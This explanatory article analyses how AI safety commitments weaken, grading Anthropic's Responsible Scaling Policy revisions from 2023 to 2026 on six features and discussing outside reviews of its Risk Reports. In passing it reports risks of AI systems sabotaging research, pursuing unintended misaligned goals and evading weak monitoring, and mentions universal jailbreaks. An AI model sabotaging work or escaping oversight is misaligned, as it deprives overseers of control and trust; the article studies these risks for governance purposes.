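# How AI safety commitments weaken between research, company policy and law

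## What a safety commitment contains and how it can weaken

An AI safety commitment is a promise by a company or government to do something specific about the severe risks of advanced AI, such as testing a model before release or withholding it if it could help someone build a biological weapon. Since 2023, many leading AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have collected such promises in a safety framework, a published policy on how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Governments have written similar promises into pledges, codes of practice and statutes. Many of the ideas, and some of the wording, originated in a few research proposals from 2023 and 2024.

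A commitment can weaken at each of these steps, and whenever its maker revises it. For example, "will" becomes "may", or a required outside audit becomes optional. Some of these changes are sensible fixes to rules that never worked. Distinguishing those fixes from changes that just weaken a commitment requires a fairly exact idea of what a commitment contains.

### If-then commitments

Most safety frameworks rest on if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to apply stated safeguards, or stop, if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Suppose a model's coaching could give someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no specialist training, a better than 10 percent chance of making and releasing a catastrophic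 chemical or biological weapon. That level of ability is the capability threshold. A developer whose model reaches it must apply two safeguards to lower the risk. It must offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting such help. It must also store the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. The first safeguard depends on the second, because anyone who has the weights can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

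A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing a model if the required safeguards are not in place. Without them, the developer must not release the model or even keep it. In practice, the pause would have to start earlier, when tests show the model getting close to the point where those safeguards are required.

Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about the danger can accept the same text. Someone who expects such a model next year gets real protection, while someone who thinks it will never arrive has agreed to little more than a testing programme.

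If-then commitments are difficult to apply because developers can't directly test whether the "if" condition has been met. An ideal test would give novices a laboratory and the model and see whether they produced a weapon, but nobody can run that test. Developers mostly run far easier ones, such as sets of biology questions. A model that fails an easy test is probably well short of the threshold, but passing is much weaker evidence that it has reached the threshold, so some frameworks leave a buffer and require safeguards before a model clearly has the capability. Testers can also underrate a model by prompting it badly, or overrate it because it memorised the answers. Thresholds therefore rest on proxies. If a proxy turns out to be poor, a company has a legitimate reason to rewrite the threshold, but it can also use the poor proxy as an excuse.

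### The research proposals

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and was then called ARC Evals, set out the general form in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). By its definition, a responsible scaling policy states what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its present protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to go on deploying models or making them more capable. METR wanted five components in such a policy:

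- limits, the specific observations that would show further scaling to be unsafe;
- protections, the measures needed to contain the risk;
- evaluation, the procedures for catching early warning signs;
- response, including readiness to pause;
- accountability, so that outsiders can tell whether the developer keeps its word.

Accountability extended to the policy's own future: developers were not to change it in a rushed or opaque way.

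METR also included an escape clause, a provision that lets the promisor set a commitment aside under stated conditions. In some scenarios, a developer could keep scaling if it concluded that its rivals' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and that it had exhausted every other remedy, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky's sample escape clause in the Carnegie Endowment primer is much shorter. It lets a company stop complying if a rival outside the commitments is close to building a more capable model. It doesn't require the company to admit the danger, so a company could use it quietly, though Karnofsky refers readers to METR for fuller language. Both are competitor clauses, meaning escape clauses triggered by a rival's conduct.

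METR called for strong protection of model weights without saying how strong. The American research organisation RAND (2024) supplied a scale in its report on securing model weights. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources, catalogued 38 ways of stealing weights, and estimated with the experts' help which attacks each class could carry out. The report defines five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop, and lists measures that would probably suffice for each level.

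| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and hobbyist hackers | – |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | – |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

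The experts broadly agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some held that SL3 measures would stop everyone, and others that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND judged SL5 out of reach at the time and described its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Google DeepMind and Anthropic nevertheless drew on the guidelines in their frameworks, where a change of one level can matter a good deal. A company that lowered its promise from SL3 to SL2 would no longer be promising protection against its own staff, because SL2 does not cover insiders. Wording can also become more detailed as it passes from one document to another. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which appeared in 2026, is a first attempt to turn RAND's top level into a security standard for AI data centres.

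*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of what specialists thought companies should do. In April and May 2023, the survey invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 51 replied. Of these, 98 percent agreed somewhat or strongly that companies should commission third-party audits before deploying powerful models, and the mean score was 1.8. The statement that companies should pause development on detecting "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" had a mean score of 1.6. Company respondents agreed with it less than the others did (1.4 against 1.9), though the difference was not statistically significant.

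This is good evidence that outside audits and pauses had wide support among specialists before any company had published a framework, but poor evidence that anyone had agreed on terms. The researchers used their own judgment of who counted as an expert to pick the sample. They also suspected that the abstract wording had raised agreement, and they did not ask when companies should adopt each practice. The item on offering powerful models only through a controlled online interface was worded "should strongly consider", where other items used "should", and the researchers thought a plainer wording might have scored lower. A quarter of those who answered an item naming particular risk-management frameworks chose "I don't know". A later review, the *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety*, added that company staff may have been endorsing practices taken from their own companies.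 In the pause item, nearly any dispute between a company and a regulator might be over the meaning of "sufficiently".

### From paper to statute

Schuett and colleagues outlined how such ideas become law: companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies adopt them, and legislators turn the standards into statutes, though these steps often run in parallel. Karnofsky's 2024 timetable was similar, with one to two years of voluntary commitments, then formal standards and outside audits, and regulation perhaps two years away. He did not expect voluntary promises alone to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities.

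Anthropic (2023) published the first company policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post, though METR had already been consulting with several parties on the idea. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* says that perhaps the policy's most notable feature is the commitment "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever the company's safety procedures fall behind. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined later.

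METR's comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) lists twelve companies with a published framework. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve had a provision for updating the policy. METR recorded whether each element was present, not how strong it was. The organisation SaferAI has graded twelve frameworks on strength.

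Capability thresholds show how a commitment can change as it moves from research into policy and law. In 2023 METR asked developers to name specific observations that would make further scaling unsafe. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the largest AI developers, requires a company to publish and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds". This provision has the force of law, which METR's proposal lacked, but it leaves the choice of threshold to the company. Because a commitment can become stronger in one respect and weaker in another, it helps to grade its features separately.

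### Six features of a commitment

Treaties raise the same problem. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) grades international agreements on three dimensions that can vary independently: obligation, precision and delegation. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear weapons tests, for instance, is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority to third parties. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise but explicitly non-binding.

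**Obligation** is how firmly the promisor is bound. The scale that Abbott and colleagues use runs from unconditional duties, through duties with conditions and escape clauses, to exhortations and explicit statements that the promisor does not intend to be bound. Few company frameworks began as law, so how firmly they bind depends mostly on their verbs and qualifiers. Discretionary language, such as "may", "as appropriate" or "if deemed necessary", lets the promisor decide whether to do the promised act. Escape clauses differ in who decides whether their conditions are met. The European Convention on Human Rights lets states restrict certain rights in an emergency, but under precise terms and a court's supervision. Most arms control treaties let a state withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A competitor clause that the company alone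 interprets works like these withdrawal clauses.

**Precision** is how little room the words leave for reasonable disagreement about what they require. Vague rules are tolerable where someone independent fills in the details, as American courts have done with the Sherman Act's broad ban on conspiracies in restraint of trade. Abbott and colleagues observe that most international relations lack such an institution, so the actors a vague norm should restrain usually interpret it themselves. An AI company applying its own framework is in the same position. A precise rule is also not necessarily a strict one. "Drive slowly" may slow traffic more than a limit of 55 miles per hour if drivers normally do 50.

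**Verification** is a narrower version of the third dimension, delegation. Abbott and colleagues use delegation to mean any authority that the parties hand to outsiders, from monitoring to binding judgment to making new rules. AI developers have handed over little of this authority, so the question is usually whether anyone outside the company can check that it keeps its commitments, and with what access.

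The remaining features cover things that the treaty scholars could leave out or take for granted. The scholars deliberately set aside what a rule demands and how strict it is, since a binding treaty and a non-binding declaration can have identical content. A study of weakening has to include both, because a company could keep a promise binding, precise and audited while narrowing it to one risk and one model. **Scope** therefore records which models, risks and stages of development a commitment covers.

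**Consequence** is what follows if the promisor fails to meet the condition. A state that breaches a treaty incurs legal responsibility and a duty to make reparation, whether or not the treaty mentions either. A voluntary framework has no such background law of its own, so its text has to state any consequence, such as withholding the model from release or stopping training. **Revisability** is how easily the promisor can change the terms. International law has rules for amending treaties, and a state may not disregard a treaty merely because its preferences have changed. A company that writes a voluntary framework can usually rewrite it alone, and it owes only the notice and reasons it has promised to give.

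An invented clause shows the features at work. The first version reads:

> The company will not release a model, or use it internally, if the model gives a novice a greater than 10 percent chance of making a biological weapon, unless an outside auditor has confirmed that the safeguards block such help. The company will give 60 days' public notice, with reasons, before changing this rule.

A year later the company replaces it:

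> Before releasing a model that could significantly assist in making a biological weapon, the company will apply appropriate safeguards and may seek outside review. If the safeguards fall short, it will consider further steps, which may include delaying release. The company may update this policy from time to time.

| Feature | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Strong: "will not" | Middling: "will apply", but only what the company finds appropriate |
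| Precision | Strong on paper: a number, though a hard one to measure | Weak: "significantly", "appropriate" |
| Scope | Strong: release and internal use | Middling: release only, though help to experts now counts too |
| Verification | Strong: an auditor must confirm | Weak: outside review is optional |
| Consequence | Strong: the model stays out of use | Weak: the company considers further steps |
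| Revisability | Strong: public notice and reasons | Weak: changes at any time, without notice |

The grades are rough and can't be added into a total, because nobody has worked out how to weigh precision against having an auditor. Every feature got weaker, although scope widened in some ways while narrowing in others. The revised clause still has a threshold, safeguards, outside review, a possible delay and an update provision, so both versions would pass a checklist of elements.

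### Dilution and correction

Dilution is a change that weakens one or more of the six features without an equivalent gain elsewhere or evidence that the original was mistaken. Correction is a change that weakens a feature for a stated reason that outsiders can check, such as proof that a threshold measured the wrong thing. Companies need to be able to make corrections. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many current tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived within a year or two, and a company that could never change its framework would have to keep them.

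Suppose the company had explained that nobody can measure a 10 percent chance of success without an experiment that might produce a real weapon. It therefore replaces the number with a laboratory exercise using a harmless organism and publishes the pass mark. A biologist outside the company can judge that reasoning, and the reasoning accounts for the whole change to the test. This would be a correction, even if the new test turned out somewhat more lenient. But the difficulty of measurement does not explain why the company also removed the auditor and internal use from the commitment. Those changes would be dilution, even though the same revision also contains a correction.

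So each weakened feature needs its own evidence. Whoever made the commitment must have given a reason that outsiders can check and that explains that particular change. An offsetting gain can also justify a revision. If a company removed the number from a threshold but let an independent body decide when a model had crossed it, the commitment would be less precise but easier to verify, and might well be stronger overall.

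A company may weaken a clause because a rival has released a similar model without safeguards. Anyone can verify the release, and it makes the commitment harder to keep, but it doesn't show that the threshold was in the wrong place or that the safeguard was useless. Weakening the clause for this reason therefore counts as dilution, even though the decision may have been right.

METR's own post is a small example of how to revise openly. The first version, *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, called such policies "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of catastrophe. A month later, METR toned this down and added that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It dated the edit, explained that some readers had worried it would seem to be calling such policies a good substitute for regulation, and linked to the original, so readers can compare the versions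 in minutes. The post was an argument rather than a commitment, but a company can make changes to its commitments similarly easy to check by publishing a change log that lists what changed between versions, ideally with reasons.

All of this concerns public texts, and a company's practice can change separately. RAND notes that AI companies hold security information that they cannot responsibly publish, so a company may make its passage on security vaguer while keeping its defences the same or even tightening them. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues strongly suspected that Anthropic was monitoring its deployed models but could find no public statement from the company saying so. A company can also keep its framework the same word for word while it runs easier tests, or makes less effort to draw out what a model can do, and reports that the model is below the threshold.

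Abbott and colleagues left compliance out of their definition for a related reason. If a rule counted as strong only when people obeyed it, nobody could ask whether strong rules make people obey. Dilution likewise describes the text, and does not by itself show that a company has become less careful. But the text is what customers and regulators can hold a company to, and under SB 53 a large developer in California must legally comply with the framework it publishes.

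## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first company safety framework, and many later ones used it as a template. Anthropic has published nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The early versions grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 safeguards applied to the models of 2023 and 2024. ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons, and ASL-4 and above were for models still several generations away. Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach the next level and the company did not have the matching safeguards.

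Anthropic (2026) keeps the versions of the policy on a public page, with marked-up comparisons for several of them. The change log at the end of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) gives reasons for most of the changes.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Safety levels, a pause commitment, an exception for emergencies |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Looser testing rules, a broader escape clause, a threshold for AI research |
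| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New higher thresholds; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Fewer insiders covered by ASL-3 security |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No general pause commitment; industry recommendations, Roadmap and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; a statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power over outside review for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
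| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrower AI research threshold; new rules on who sees unredacted reports |

### Looser tests and a wider exit

Version 1.0 required Anthropic to test its models every three months, devote 1 percent of compute to drawing out their abilities, and keep a sixfold buffer in scale between current models and the next threshold. Version 2.0 replaced the percentage and the buffer with general requirements, such as matching the effort a real attacker would make, and lengthened the testing interval to six months. Anthropic said that the three-month deadline had pushed its teams to test often instead of testing well, and that the science was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

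Anthropic also admitted four lapses under the old rules. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic prompting techniques, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic also replaced some placeholder tasks without updating the policy, though an ambiguous clause arguably required an update. Version 2.0 relaxed two of the rules Anthropic had missed, those on test timing and the sixfold buffer.

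Most of these changes count as corrections, and outside testers can judge the explanation for themselves, even if it looks convenient. But the changes also made compliance harder to check, because an outsider can tell whether a company tested on schedule but can hardly tell whether it tried as hard as a determined attacker would.

Version 2.0 of the policy broadened its escape clause. Version 1.0 had let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes version 1.0's example of a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, in a situation where AI itself would help to stop it. A footnote in version 2.0 said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent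 safeguards. Ordinary commercial rivalry could meet this condition. If Anthropic did lower its safeguards, it would invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

The change log lists eleven notable changes in version 2.0, but the wider clause is not among them. In the same entry, Anthropic said it was keeping its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Anyone who relied on the log would have thought the pause commitment was as firm as before. The change was dilution, because a rival's conduct is not evidence that a threshold was in the wrong place.

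### Defining the next level in advance

In its early policy, Anthropic promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Without such a promise, a company could have a dangerous model and no agreed way to tell how dangerous it was. Anthropic removed the promise in version 2.1 because, it said, capability thresholds do not naturally come in discrete groups. It would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

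A model might become very good at AI research while remaining mediocre at biology, which makes numbered levels awkward. But Anthropic could still have kept the deadline by promising to define the next threshold in each field before a model reached the current one. The same update did define higher thresholds, including one for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme, but it removed the obligation to define later ones by a deadline. Two months later Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards, at about the point where the old promise would have called for ASL-4 tests.

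Version 3.0 went further and stopped using safety levels for future models. Anthropic now considers fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and instead asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. This change weakened the policy less than it seems, because ASL-4 had never been clearly defined. Anthropic says it deliberately left the later levels vague and hoped to add the details later.

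### Insiders and stolen weights

Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May 2025 and amended a single footnote. Until then, the ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards later that month.

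Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that the weapons threat at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak, a prompting trick that defeats all kinds of refusals, was more likely than theft to cause this, and only a small number of employees might be able to steal the weights. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic said the danger was mainly sabotage by the AI itself.

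Outsiders can check this argument, and it has a gap. A single insider who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model, and Anthropic couldn't recall the weights the way it can patch a jailbreak. Anthropic also narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it. If it could already have met the older version, it is hard to see why it needed to change the footnote that month. The change is best classed as dilution with a serious but incomplete defence.

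Version 2.0 had already reduced the security promise by dropping an ASL-2 commitment to protect against distillation, in which someone trains a copycat model on another model's outputs. Anthropic's stated reason was that models at that level were not yet dangerous enough for distillation to matter. That reason is stronger, since Anthropic's own thresholds made the same distinction.

### Version 3.0: a plan for Anthropic and advice for everyone else

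Anthropic described version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite. For each capability threshold, the policy now lists separately what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarizes the current wording.

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic technical training in making known types of chemical or biological weapon | ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly likelier to cause catastrophe |
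| A substitute for the few experts able to develop novel weapons | ASL-3 protections across more uses, and policy advice on early detection | A similar argument covering well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
| AI systems with enough access and skill to commit serious sabotage | Published accounts of capabilities, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that the systems will not commit such sabotage |
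| AI that replaces or dramatically accelerates large research teams | Security research, full logging of critical AI development, alignment tests, better attacks on its own safeguards | Security near SL4, and controls on every insider, up to the chief executive |

Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally." As Williams and Freund describe the change, the old policy started from a high level of protection and let Anthropic go lower if its rivals did, while the new one starts lower and has Anthropic go higher only if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic gave up promises about the future, above all to protect model weights against leading state-backed attackers, the level of security that RAND calls SL4, but it did not lower any safeguard already in place.

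The pause commitment still applies in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the AI research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Both commitments require detailed knowledge of competitors' unreleased models and private safeguards, which Anthropic concedes it will often lack. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor has adopted at similar cost, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

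Version 3.1 added that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances, and in the current text Anthropic promises to "strongly consider" doing so. Any company is already free to pause its own work, so the addition creates no duty.

Version 3.0 also changed which risks the policy covers. It made sabotage by AI systems a separate category and dropped radiological and nuclear risks. It also dropped cyber operations, which Anthropic had listed only as under active assessment. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removals in the new policy. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks unlikely to end in catastrophe, but outsiders cannot check whether that was the reason.

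### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

The main reason was a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) added that parts of its original plan had failed. It had hoped to persuade other companies and governments to act once a model crossed a threshold, but its models fell into a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. Even a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. The US federal government had also turned towards competitiveness and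 growth.

Anthropic considered writing ASL-4 and ASL-5 rules that it could easily satisfy, but rejected the idea as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Such rules would have kept the appearance of the old commitments without their substance, and openly restructuring the policy was clearly better.

Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 Carnegie primer explained if-then commitments, led the work on version 3.0. Williams and Freund report another reason for the rewrite. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop altogether. This gave the company a motive not to declare it, which might have misled the public about the risk.

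The ambiguity of the tests is a good reason for Anthropic to change how it measures a threshold, but not to stop promising to act once it believes a model has crossed one. The collective action argument does offer a reason to stop, but it concerns the disadvantages of keeping the promise, not whether the promised safeguards were needed. Anthropic still recommends those safeguards to the industry. It also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while rivals continued, had "not yet arisen". So by the definitions used here, dropping the pause commitment was dilution unless the new measures make up for it, even if Anthropic was right about the collective action problem.

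Anthropic's example of an impossible safeguard also doesn't fully support its argument. It cited RAND's judgment that SL5 security was out of reach, but the standard it moved into the industry recommendations is the lower SL4.

### Was the old promise binding?

Critics objected as much to how Anthropic had presented the old policy as to the new text. According to Williams and Freund, Karnofsky describes the biggest change in version 3.0 as a move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. Others reply that the commitment was more than implied. Anthropic had called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, and had said the promise to pause was perhaps its most notable feature. The exception to that promise was in a footnote. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding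 promise and failed to correct it.

The word "implied" fits version 2.0, with its broad competitor clause, much better than version 1.0, which made an exception only for an extreme emergency. Anyone who took the pause commitment literally in 2023 read the policy correctly.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought a real pause was likely. They thought Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the promise to pause and invoke the escape clause when the time came, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third option because invoking the clause would have tempted the company to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even if it wasn't.

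They still have substantial worries. They think that without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that an admission of high risk in a report will alarm the public less than a pause would. Other companies may cite the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. They also think Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying the most capable models. In their view, a company that blames weak regulation should lobby harder for strong regulation.

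Anthropic had another option that their list omits. It could have kept the pause commitment and added METR's 2023 requirement to admit the danger, which would have made the escape clause harder to use quietly. Version 3.0 adopts part of that idea. If a decision to proceed rests heavily on the argument that rivals pose the risk anyway, it needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to elect some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic must also publish its comparison with competitors and describe its efforts to get regulation. It still has an incentive to play down its own share of the risk, but more people must approve the decision.

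### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic has repeatedly changed its AI research threshold. Version 2.0 introduced it, and version 2.1 split it in two. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could fully do the job of a junior, remote-only Anthropic researcher, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Version 3.0 kept only the higher threshold, defined as compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one.

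On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and this requirement. The timing is consistent with Karnofsky's point about incentives, and equally with the suspicion that a company will move a threshold once its models get near it. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, because it had promised one for any model clearly more capable than the previous Opus.

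Version 3.1 clarified that the threshold meant twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers, since doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the progress. In the current text's example, normal progress triples both computing power and the efficiency of the methods, which multiplies the effective scale of models by nine. Doubled progress would multiply it by about 81.

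Version 3.4 also excluded the case in which AI tools dramatically speed up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace level. Anthropic explained in the change log that it wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, in which each gain brings a faster one. That reason is coherent. Still, three revisions in five months each excluded an easier way of meeting the threshold. The current wording partly offsets this by letting Anthropic act when it expects a doubling, before it has observed one.

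### The Roadmap

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says these are "not hard commitments", but promises to grade its progress openly and to try not to lower a goal merely because it has missed the target. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched its planned research projects on unconventional security measures and replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

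Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows the process working well. In February 2026 the company set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to break its safeguards. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. It archived the original wording beside the result, so readers can check whether the goal changed. A newer goal, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), is to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development.

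The goals are specific and have target dates, unlike the old ASL-4. But Anthropic chooses the goals, assesses its own progress, and only has to give an explanation if it falls short.

### Risk Reports and outside review

Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research. In each report, Anthropic has to explain what could go wrong, what safeguards exist, how much risk remains, and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must acknowledge significant risk from its own models even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or deployment.

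Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and has redactions so significant that a reader of the public version could not judge its conclusions. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand a review, and reviewers need its approval and cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. Version 3.4 added a requirement to disclose that each redaction exists, but loosened the rule on internal sharing, so that Anthropic must show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic's reason was that some material had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

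Anthropic has sought more review than the policy requires. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was practice for meeting later obligations, and METR reviewed it. METR (2026) also reviewed the report on Opus 4.6 and had access to an unredacted version.

In October 2026, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined the case Anthropic made in its August 2026 Risk Report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on goals that nobody intended (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected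 a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is valuable information that no earlier version of the policy would have guaranteed. It is also uncomfortable for Anthropic, because an assurance that rests on limited capability stops holding as the models improve. The terms of the review were less impressive, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and Anthropic could redact their findings or veto publication. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic had hired them before it announced broader access for independent evaluators, and they expected different terms in future. The policy's rules for a full review allow restrictions only on confidential information.

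METR had much fuller access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version stated this with less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but that those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

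Readers can't easily check that judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers speed up. Specialists also disagreed about what remained. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra was a colleague of the evaluators at METR, but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted material. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward the opposite view about July.

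### What happened when Anthropic met the threshold

Anthropic was preparing to go public that autumn, and it disclosed what happened next in filings to investors. On 2 November it wrote that it might "imminently meet" the AI research threshold. In the same filing it warned that it might rewrite the policy, as Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026) reported. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

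Under version 3.4, reaching the threshold triggers Anthropic's own plan, including the logging and security work. It is less clear whether it also makes outside review compulsory. That requirement applies to a report on a highly capable model, and a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the threshold. A day before the filing, Anthropic wrote in the safety documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the model to have crossed it. Anthropic can therefore accept that its research has reached the threshold while having no model that requires the review. The two conditional promises to delay also depend on the definition of a highly capable model.

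Anthropic then slowed down anyway. On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

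*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's steps as voluntary, says the company hopes to formalise them over time, and still calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "infeasible and undesirable". So nine months after dropping its general promise to pause, Anthropic was holding back both training and releases. It was doing more than its written policy required, which counts against the view that it dropped the promise to race ahead. But because the delay is voluntary, outsiders can't enforce it, and Anthropic can end it without breaking any rule or giving a reason.

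### The six features, then and now

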